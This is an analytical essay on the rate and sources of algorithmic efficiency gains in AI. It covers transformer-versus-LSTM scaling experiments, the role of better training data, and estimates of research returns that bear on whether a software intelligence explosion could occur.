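The most recent estimate, in Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), combines both kinds of measurement but relies mainly on the cost of running models. Prices of freely downloadable models at a fixed GPQA score imply a gain of 3.2 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Because that figure comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three estimates from training and gets 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The average is steadier than any one estimate, but Byrnes's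 criticism applies to it.

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. It happens in none of the cases in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### The effort behind the rate

The yearly rate of efficiency improvement doesn't measure how much work the improvement took. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while the compute needed to match AlexNet was falling. Hernandez and Brown thought this extra investment was probably important for maintaining the pace of progress.

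Suppose efficiency now improves tenfold a year. If cumulative research effort doubles in that year, the returns to research, r, are about 3.3. If effort grows tenfold, r is 1, and if it grows a hundredfold, r is 0.5. Progress could therefore speed up or slow down once AI does the research, even though the measured rate is the same in each case.

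## How much the gains depended on architecture and scale

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the newer model should have been about a million times as efficient to train. Epoch AI doubts this, because both models are transformers and their designs don't look very different. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt older kinds of language model and measured how much compute each later improvement saved. Most saved little. They estimate that most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from switching architectures from the LSTM to the transformer, and that the value of this switch grew as developers spent more on compute.

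### LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time. After each token it updates a fixed-size memory, and it predicts the next token from that memory alone. A name from the start of a long document can affect the prediction only if the memory still holds some trace of it.

A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available. It uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones and draw information from those that matter. Long texts therefore take much more computation, since doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. But a transformer can process a whole training text at once, whereas an LSTM must finish each token before it starts the next. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, regard this as the transformer's key benefit, because it lets developers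 make better use of their chips. Processing the text at once saves time more than arithmetic, so FLOP counts barely reflect the benefit.

### Gains from single components

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, the values a model learns in training. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative. After each swap, they retuned the learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed prediction error.

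| Older component | Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each block of the network | Normalization before each block | 1.87 times |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 times |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 times |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 times |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 times |
| Inverse-square-root learning-rate schedule | Cosine schedule | Less than 1.05 times |

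Normalization, such as LayerNorm or RMSNorm, keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting parameters after each batch of text. Position encoding represents the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a simple operation each layer applies to its values.

Together, the changes, including the switch from an LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. For the changes since 2017 alone, the measured gain was 1.33, compared with a product of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the newer parts around it. Testing old parts one at a time this way would overestimate how much each new part contributed.

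The size of this effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the changes since 2017 gave a gain of 2.7 times, which is much closer to 3.55. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no shortfall in a similar test, in which they added LayerNorm, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention to a model of about 50 million parameters. The separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the combined gain was 3.48.

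These gains are all much smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for the period. Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for three improvements they couldn't easily test: mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. This raised the total at small scale to about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the extrapolated gain.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

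To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained plain LSTMs, transformers without the post-2017 changes, and modern transformers at many sizes. The largest transformers had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

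No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum error of 1.9 from each result. The remaining error, L, falls as a power of training compute, C:

- LSTM: L = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Old-style transformer: L = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- Modern transformer: L = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

A larger exponent means that extra compute reduces the error faster. The efficiency gain follows from asking how much compute an LSTM would need to match an old-style transformer. If the transformer uses C and the LSTM uses C_LSTM, their errors are equal when:

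39.7 × C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Solving for C_LSTM and dividing by C gives the gain:

C_LSTM / C = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33

Because the two exponents differ, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.33, or about 2.1. If they were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

| Compute used by the transformer (FLOP) | Efficiency gain over the LSTM |
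|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 times |
| 10^18 | 62 times |
| 10^20 | 280 times |
| 10^22 | 1,300 times |

The transformer is the same in all of these rows. A developer who kept the 2017 design and only bought more chips each year would see the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keep growing.

The old and new transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the post-2017 changes as constant. Taken literally, the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would raise that gain to about 2 at 2023 budgets. Their tests of the two optimizers also gave almost parallel curves.

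### The breakdown at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 times | 100% |

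The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The last 2.6-fold gain includes a factor of 2 for the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The total gain works out to about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation is 6.5 times as large as this total, and better data may explain part of the difference.

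The rebalancing in the table concerns how developers divide a compute budget. They can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on model size. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give very different plans for the 2023 budget:

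| Rule | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | 6 billion | 370 billion tokens |

The Chinchilla rule reaches the same error as the Kaplan rule with 3.7 times less compute. The saving grows with scale. The two rules are almost equally good at 10^19 FLOP, but by the same formulas the Chinchilla rule needs about 3.4 times less compute at 10^22 FLOP and 18 times less at 10^24. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the field may not have gained the full 3.7-fold saving from switching.

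At a small scale of 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress is estimated at around 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years. A university group with a few chips has therefore gained far less from algorithms than a large company has.

### The choice of reference model

Scale-dependent gains also mean that researchers can correctly report different rates of progress for the same models, depending on which older design they use for comparison. Suppose a developer trains one mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each with 4.1 times the compute of the last, and never changes the algorithm. Compared with an LSTM, the models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year, or 11-fold over five years, because more compute keeps widening the transformer's lead. But compared with an ordinary "dense" transformer, in which every token uses the whole network,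 each model is twice as efficient, so growth is zero.

This is a serious problem for forecasts that extrapolate from past efficiency gains, because a trend measured against an old design can continue even if nobody improves on current models.

The zero in the example depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts designs always save a factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates, 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain rises with compute. Sanderson and colleagues give a range of 7 to 11 times, although the upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways. If the gain at 2023 compute were 7 instead of 2, the total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, roughly half of Ho and colleagues' extrapolation. This would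 strengthen the case that scale matters, but progress measured against dense transformers would no longer look flat.

### Testing the extrapolation

The experiments are tiny by current standards. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times what the largest LSTM run used, and Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the study, called such an extrapolation heroic. The difference between the exponents might change with scale. Extrapolating from small models has misled researchers before, as later work traced the mistaken exponents behind Kaplan's advice partly to the small size of the models used.

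Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain depends on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If the gap is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the measured error at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. If the curves don't have to match the measurements, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million times. The narrower range is the fairer test because the wider one includes curves that contradict the experiments, but its upper end is still 74 times its lower end. In most of these tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for more than half of the progress.

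Exponents also vary between studies. The modern transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in one earlier replication, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. The breakdown combines results with different exponents, taking the factor of 3.7 for rebalancing from Hoffmann's curve and the LSTM comparison from the new experiments.

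The LSTM may also have performed worse than it could have. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the LSTM's learning rate as carefully as the transformer's and found that a two-layer version did worse. But most of the LSTM's other settings came from a 2017 study with a different training regime. One of these, dropout, was harmful, and removing it lowered the error from 6.5 to 5.9. Another limits the learning signal to 32 tokens at a time, which could prevent the LSTM from learning longer connections. If better settings would help large LSTMs more than small ones, the true gap in exponents is narrower than the measured one.

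Training all the models on passages of only 128 tokens, about a hundred words, could have had the opposite effect, because the LSTM's limited memory mattered less than it would with long documents.

Evidence from larger models suggests that the transformer's advantage was real but perhaps smaller than Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply. Sanderson and colleagues went back to the translation results in the original 2017 transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-French model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the smaller of two transformers matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less compute. The larger transformer matched a group of convolutional networks with about 52 times less. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply gains of roughly 90 and 175 times at the same budgets. Some of the difference must come from the models used for comparison, since the best translation systems of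 2017 were stronger than a plain LSTM.

Ho and colleagues had attributed only a 7-fold gain to the transformer, about 20% of their total on a logarithmic scale. They warned that this estimate could be too low if the transformer's main contribution was to make large amounts of compute useful, and the new experiments support that explanation. But scale-dependent gains can't explain all progress. Epoch AI notes that AI abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is probably the reason.

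### Small changes rarely help

Several teams have independently found, at larger scales, that individual components add little, so this finding is much better established than the exact exponents. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to a 223-million-parameter transformer. They kept the data, training settings and code the same, and found that most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

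Those that did help were mostly minor, such as new activation functions and RMSNorm, or had a drawback, such as more parameters or slower training. Several others had been invented in the same codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that some improvements depend on details of the surrounding software. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

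Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas. They trained 19 modified transformers and an unmodified one, each with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored them on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. Six modifications appeared to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. With so many comparisons, some should look good by chance, and after correcting for this, only two improvements remained. The better one raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. All three attempts to train the other at 3 billion parameters failed.

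These are harsh tests, because Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each idea. An idea that did poorly may be bad, or it may need its own settings or more compute. One of the worst performers came from the team behind the Kimi models, which has a lot of experience with large systems. Still, all these ideas had already appeared in papers reporting gains, so the success rate among everything researchers try must be lower.

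Zhao and colleagues also found that prediction error can be a misleading measure of ability. One change to attention raised the error by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 percentage points. Gundlach and colleagues measured only prediction error, so the efficiency gains they found may not correspond to equal gains in ability.

### Newer rivals to the transformer

Recurrent designs, which read text in sequence as an LSTM does, don't necessarily scale worse than transformers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that keeps a fixed-size memory but can process many tokens in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well above the budget to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. At every level of compute, the xLSTM had a lower prediction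 error than a transformer modelled on Llama 2.

Beck and colleagues explain this partly by compute. The xLSTM uses less compute to relate tokens to each other, and the saving grows with the length of the text, so the same total compute can train a larger model. The comparison may favour the xLSTM, since both kinds of model used training settings first chosen for it. One member of the team, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. The team tested only how well the models predict text. But the results are strong evidence that the old LSTM scaled poorly because of its particular design, not because it was recurrent.

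Many developers now combine both approaches. In *Olmo Hybrid*, the most careful large comparison, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced the attention in three-quarters of its layers with a modern recurrent mechanism. The hybrid reached the same prediction error with 35% fewer tokens, an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times, and the same score on the MMLU knowledge test with 49% fewer, a gain of about 2 times.

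Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's saving in training text will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This projection is less certain than the result at 7 billion, because the fitted exponents of the two designs are statistically indistinguishable. If both exponents are 0.22, the clearest difference between the curves, which is how efficiently each design learns from data, amounts to a constant factor of about 1.8.

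Their theory also predicts a constant factor. It treats language as a huge collection of small tasks, only some of which a given architecture can represent compactly. A more expressive architecture learns more of them with the same parameters and data. In the theory, this lowers the error at every scale but doesn't change the exponent. The theory fits the hybrid well, but it doesn't explain why the plain LSTM should have a different exponent, which is another reason to repeat that comparison with larger models.

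According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), recent open models including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 are already hybrids, with full attention in only a minority of their layers. The measured training gain from switching to hybrids is less than a tenth of the gain that Sanderson and colleagues estimate for the 2017 transformer.

### Architecture and the cost of improvement

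Small changes take little compute to test. Each of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models took about 16 hours to train on eight chips. But only one of 19 published ideas gave a clear gain that also held up in a larger model, and that gain was small, so finding a useful improvement takes much more compute than running one test. Interactions between components increase the compute needed. In McNerney and colleagues' model of technology, improvement slows when a change to one part affects others. The Model T effect and the failure of ideas to transfer between codebases both suggest that the parts of a transformer interact in this way.

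Large design changes have been far more valuable but much rarer. No other architecture change between 2012 and 2023 had an effect close to the transformer's, and a single case isn't enough to establish how often such discoveries happen or how much work they take. None of these experiments counted the researchers who tried other architectures and failed.

Some useful ideas are also hard to recognize without a lot of compute. Sanderson and colleagues tested two forms of attention designed to use fewer resources. In a model with 50 million parameters, sparse attention was only 0.52 times as efficient as standard attention, and multi-query attention 0.67 times. At 110 million, both were above 0.9. Neither beat standard attention in these tests, but a researcher who saw only the smaller model's results would probably have rejected both. Small tests can also overstate an idea's benefit. In the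 same experiments, the combined gain from LayerNorm, rotary encoding and faster attention fell from 3.5 times in the smaller model to 1.8 times in the larger one.

Forethought argues that more compute therefore makes some discoveries easier. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 at today's scale, so somebody would have noticed it by now even if nobody had in 2017. This argument is weaker for the transformer, which already had a clear advantage in very small experiments, than for the Chinchilla rule, which was hardly better than its predecessor below 10^20 FLOP.

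The best evidence here for Bostrom's claim that architectures differ greatly in recalcitrance concerns hardware. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, halving the error above the minimum takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM but only 1,700 times as much with a modern transformer. The same spending on chips therefore improves a transformer much more than an LSTM. The design with more potential can also start out behind, as in Bostrom's example of two subsystems. The curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice, although nobody fitted the curves to such small models.

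Some evidence also supports his idea that one insight can produce a sudden jump. Estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain at 2017 budgets range from 20 to 77 times, equal to four to six years of progress at the average rate of 2.1 times a year. Developers could have had that gain without buying more chips. But Ho and colleagues saw no clear change in the overall rate of progress after 2017, and much of the transformer's later advantage came only as budgets grew.

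Whether a better architecture makes further algorithmic improvements easier to find matters more for a lasting acceleration, but the evidence on this is weaker. The transformer did not obviously make them easier to find. The refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested came from several years of work by a rapidly growing field, yet their gains multiplied together came to less than a factor of 4. The LSTM looked like a dead end until researchers redesigned it. This history fits Bostrom's view that the recalcitrance of algorithms is hard to predict, but it gives little reason to expect recalcitrance to fall after the next breakthrough.

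## How much of the gain came from better training data

Bostrom distinguished a system's algorithms from its content, or what it knows, but conceded that the line between them is "very unsharp" for many systems. In a language model, facts and skills are stored in the same parameters, so better training text can look exactly like a better algorithm. If most of the measured efficiency gain came from data, then algorithms have been harder to improve than the yearly rates suggest, and further progress depends on developers continuing to find better data.

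### Old models with new data

In a September 2026 study for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the effects of better training data and better model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select the most useful pages.

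Training budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Prediction error isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten relatively easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They then found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or collection matched the score an older one reached at a given budget.

| | Newer data | Newer model recipe | Both together |
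|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain per year | 1.51 times | 1.24 times | 1.57 times |
| Error range (one standard deviation) | 1.45 to 1.57 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Total gain, 2019–2025 | 12.0 times | 3.7 times | about 15 times |

The gain from data was about three times as large as the gain from model recipes. This is compatible with the component experiments, in which most of the gain came from the transformer, because those experiments started from the LSTM, while GPT-2 was already a transformer. They also measured prediction error on a fixed text, which better training data barely reduces, as Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes had guessed that better data made nanochat about 8 times cheaper to train than GPT-2, which is not far from Patel and Han's figure of 12.

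### Why the two gains don't multiply

If the gains from data and recipes were independent, they would multiply to about 44, but the joint gain is only about 15. Measurement error doesn't easily explain the gap, because over six years even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to about 26, while the high end of the joint range is 20. Patel and Han note that the joint figure isn't the product of the other two, but they don't explain why.

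Patel and Han also report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, based on test scores at a single budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They gave each recipe and each text collection a fixed number of points, and the sums accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. This independence seems to make the puzzle worse, but efficiency gains need not multiply even if points add perfectly, because the compute needed to gain a point depends on how steeply scores rise with compute.

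Suppose the 2019 pair scores 30 at some budget. New data adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. If ten times the compute adds 6 points for a model with either improvement alone, the data gain is equivalent to 10 times the compute and the recipe gain to about 3.2 times, for a product of 32. But if ten times the compute adds 8 points for a model with both improvements, that model loses its 9-point lead when its compute falls to about a thirteenth, so the joint gain is equivalent to only about 13 times the compute.

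Something like this may have happened in the real data. The newest pair may also be an exception to the general pattern. Each of the 49 combinations had only one training run, so noise can't be separated from interactions in the other 12% of the variation.

The gap makes data's share of the progress uncertain. Assuming both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, adding the new data first gives a gain of 12 times, and the new recipe multiplies that by only 1.25. Adding the recipe first gives a gain of 3.7 times, and the data multiplies that by about 4. Data's share of the total is therefore between about half and nine-tenths on a logarithmic scale.

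### Whether the result holds for large models

Patel and Han's largest budget was about 1,300 times smaller than that of a typical notable model in 2023. They suspect data quality matters less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, but a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn something from it.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives strong evidence that filtering training data helps small models but not larger ones trained for long enough. It compared models trained on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions of that text, the strictest of which kept only 2% of it. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with the unfiltered text than with most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. But models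 with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter, given enough passes through the text. The larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order.

Mohri and colleagues project that a standard filter would stop helping on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 100 times the compute budget Davidson and Houlden assume for the first AI able to automate AI research, so filtering should stay useful for some time. But the projection is very uncertain, because the largest dataset in the experiments had only 10 billion tokens.

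Other experiments also suggest that filtering loses value as training budgets grow, but they differ on how soon. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), keeping only the best 3% of documents worked best at small budgets, and progressively lighter filters did better as budgets grew. But Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes through heavily filtered text can beat a single pass through a collection ten times as large. The efficiency gain from filtering probably shrinks as models grow, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew.

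Patel and Han may also underestimate the value of changes to the recipe because their models are small. Many of these changes matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or reducing the memory it needs. A model trained with 10^19 FLOP hardly benefits from them.

The choice of tests affects the result too. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText and includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, but it did worse in the experiment. Patel and Han think this variety added little to its score because the tests mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English web text. Tests of programming might rank the collections quite differently. The study is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models on easy tests, but the ratio could be very different for the largest models.

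### Millidge's case from larger models

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) proposed a similar experiment a year before the study appeared, and predicted that data would be the larger factor. Its main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2. Millidge argues that their architectures and training methods are almost identical, but that Qwen3 performs far better because its training data is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure.

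He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included vast numbers of synthetic maths, programming and multiple-choice problems. Nobody tests models on obscure forum posts from 2008, where Llama 2 might still do better.

Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which he believes came mostly from large AI developers. Those developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers, and they buy practice environments, such as copies of popular websites where a model can learn to carry out tasks.

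Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison exaggerates the effect of data quality, because training on more text also takes more compute. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, which he counts as a major algorithmic advance. But that method requires suitable training problems, and it works only because earlier training made models good enough to solve some of them. Data and algorithms both contributed, and there may be no correct way to divide the credit.

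### Data from other models

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the strongest part of Millidge's case is distillation and synthetic data, which is training material that AI generates. For example, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT but took 3% as much compute to train, an apparent efficiency gain of about 33 times.

That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took 3, for a total of 103. A developer who trained ten such small models from one BERT would use 130 units, or 13 per model. The saving over training a BERT-sized model each time would then be about 8 times instead of 33.

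This uncounted compute probably inflates some estimates of software progress, but it can't explain all of the estimated progress. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 analysis for this reason and still estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. They may have missed some distilled models, since developers don't always disclose how they made their training data.

One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that gains from synthetic data should count as algorithmic, because a better algorithm produces the data. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The objection is reasonable, but whether we call these gains algorithmic matters less for recalcitrance than whether the data comes from people or from AI. The supply of human writing is limited, while an improving AI might keep producing better data.

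### A limited stock or an easy target for automation

The importance of data can support the case for either a slow takeoff or a fast one. The case for a slow one starts with Patel and Han's text collections, which are mostly different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. The archive is a fixed stock, and no selection from it can be better than the best text it contains. Developers would therefore be unable to repeat many of the past gains, and r would fall as they ran out of easy ways to improve their data.

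Millidge draws a similar conclusion from the money developers spend on experts. He argues that if a model needs examples of nearly every task, it still cannot learn as people do. Covering all human skills this way would be slow and expensive, and he thinks it is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

Patel and Han report an argument for a fast takeoff from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argues that many past improvements in data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different selections of data and keeping whichever works best. Ho adds that progress through data might depend less on ever-larger training runs than progress through architecture does. He suggests that better practice environments alone might sustain an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't know how far this could go.

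AI agents can already do some of the work of choosing training data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. Each agent had ten rounds to propose a selection, train the model on it and learn from the result.

| Training examples | Average score |
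|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 31.9 |
| 10,000 chosen by the best published method tested | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by the best agent, Claude Code | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

The agents mostly adjusted details, such as the proportion of examples from each source. In one typical session, only two of the ten rounds tried a new type of method. Giving the agents research papers didn't change this, but requiring them to adapt a published method in every round did. One agent then combined two ideas into a method that beat the published ones using a tenth as much data. In longer sessions, average results kept improving for up to 50 rounds.

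This is good evidence that AI can run the cycle of testing and revision, but weaker evidence that it can find important new kinds of data. The task was small, each test took little compute, and the pool of examples was fixed. *AutoData* (2026) extends the approach to pretraining, with agents that write, run and refine programs for selecting text.

Greenblatt's point is compatible with a limited stock of human writing. Automation increases the research effort applied to data, but it doesn't add to that stock. If AI only selects from existing writing, faster research would produce a burst of progress and then exhaust the stock sooner. Sustained acceleration would require AI to create better data than people have written.

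### Forethought's case that data won't stop an explosion

In its September 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought concludes that shortfalls in data quantity, quality and coverage would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it.

It predicts that the quantity of data will cause little trouble, because software progress reduces the need for data and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It also predicts that AI will be able to provide higher-quality data than human experts can, partly because checking an answer to a hard problem is often easier than finding one.

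The coverage problem is that there is little training data about new research methods. Today's AI handles the transformer well because it was trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be only a few AI-written papers about it, which won't be enough for a system that needs many examples to learn anything. AI systems doing research could therefore match people on current methods but fall behind them on methods that AI invents. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could address it by generating large amounts of varied training material or by finding algorithms that learn from fewer examples, as people do.

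Forethought would be surprised if these problems together made an explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before one begins. Developers might need to build data for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay full automation.

Patel and Han's results are also a reason to be less confident about the explosion. Forethought relies on software progress to make up for a shortage of data, but if much of it came from selecting better human text, the record doesn't show that AI could continue that progress by other means. By Patel and Han's figures, losing the gains from data but keeping those from recipes would cut efficiency growth from 57% to 24% a year. If research effort kept growing at the same rate, r would fall by about half, enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown under many published estimates.

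Forethought acknowledges that forecasts based on past trends may be too aggressive for this reason, but it expects a one-time slowdown that leaves r unchanged. Its best evidence is that training data in many fields is already close to the best that human experts can provide. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, going beyond human data may not be much harder.

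## How much research effort each gain has taken

Estimating r, the returns to research, requires records of both research effort and efficiency gains. Nobody has counted all the work that went into AI software, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of published papers, company staff or tests run on a program. Most of their central estimates of r for AI and related software lie between about 0.8 and 3.5, and many of the uncertainty ranges include 1, the threshold for acceleration.

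### Two ways to estimate r

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but the result can be badly wrong unless both rates have been steady for a long time.

Suppose the same ten people work on a program for eight years. Its efficiency doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 2, again by the end of year 4, and again by the end of year 8. Their cumulative work also doubles each time, from 10 researcher-years to 20, 40 and 80, so r is 1. But the team never grows, so the simple method divides by zero and gives an infinite r. The method also overestimates r, though by less, whenever effort grows slowly in a young field where the early gains come easily.

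Erdil and colleagues therefore fit Jones's formula to the whole history of a field. Between two dates, the formula implies:

A₂^β − A₁^β = βθ × (total of I^λ over the period)

They add a random term to account for luck, so more effort brings more progress only on average. For chess software, this term can produce occasional large jumps, since one idea sometimes brings a big gain. They then find the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable, and divide λ by β to get r.

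This method needs many observations, and effort and efficiency must vary somewhat independently. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, the correlation between the two is 0.974, so 67 yearly figures contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 if they assume that research has some positive effect on productivity. But the data alone can't rule out that the measured research effort had no effect (p = 0.13). This weakens the economic evidence for low returns to research, though it does not suggest that returns are high.

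### Stockfish

The best-documented case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted chess ratings into efficiency with a published estimate of how much stronger Stockfish plays when it runs faster, so that a gain of about 99 rating points is equivalent to doubling its speed.

For effort, they counted the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes. These were the results:

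| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ (effect of more tests) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β (how fast improvements get harder to find) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. If tests and efficiency doubled together, progress would slow by only about 6%. The estimate of r for Stockfish is little more than one standard error from the threshold of 1, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the true value is above or below it.

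Dividing growth rates gives a very different r of 2.4, since efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. According to the fitted model, 23% growth in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish improved faster than that because it still had easy gains to make, and this early progress inflates the estimate of r based on growth rates.

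The fit also provides some evidence that effort matters. A model in which the number of tests has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the model that included effort gave the remaining data about 16 times as high a probability as the other model did. They chose the 80% cutoff so that the first part would include a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

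Cause and effect could still run the other way, because developers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly. The number of tests is also a poor measure of how much thought went into each one.

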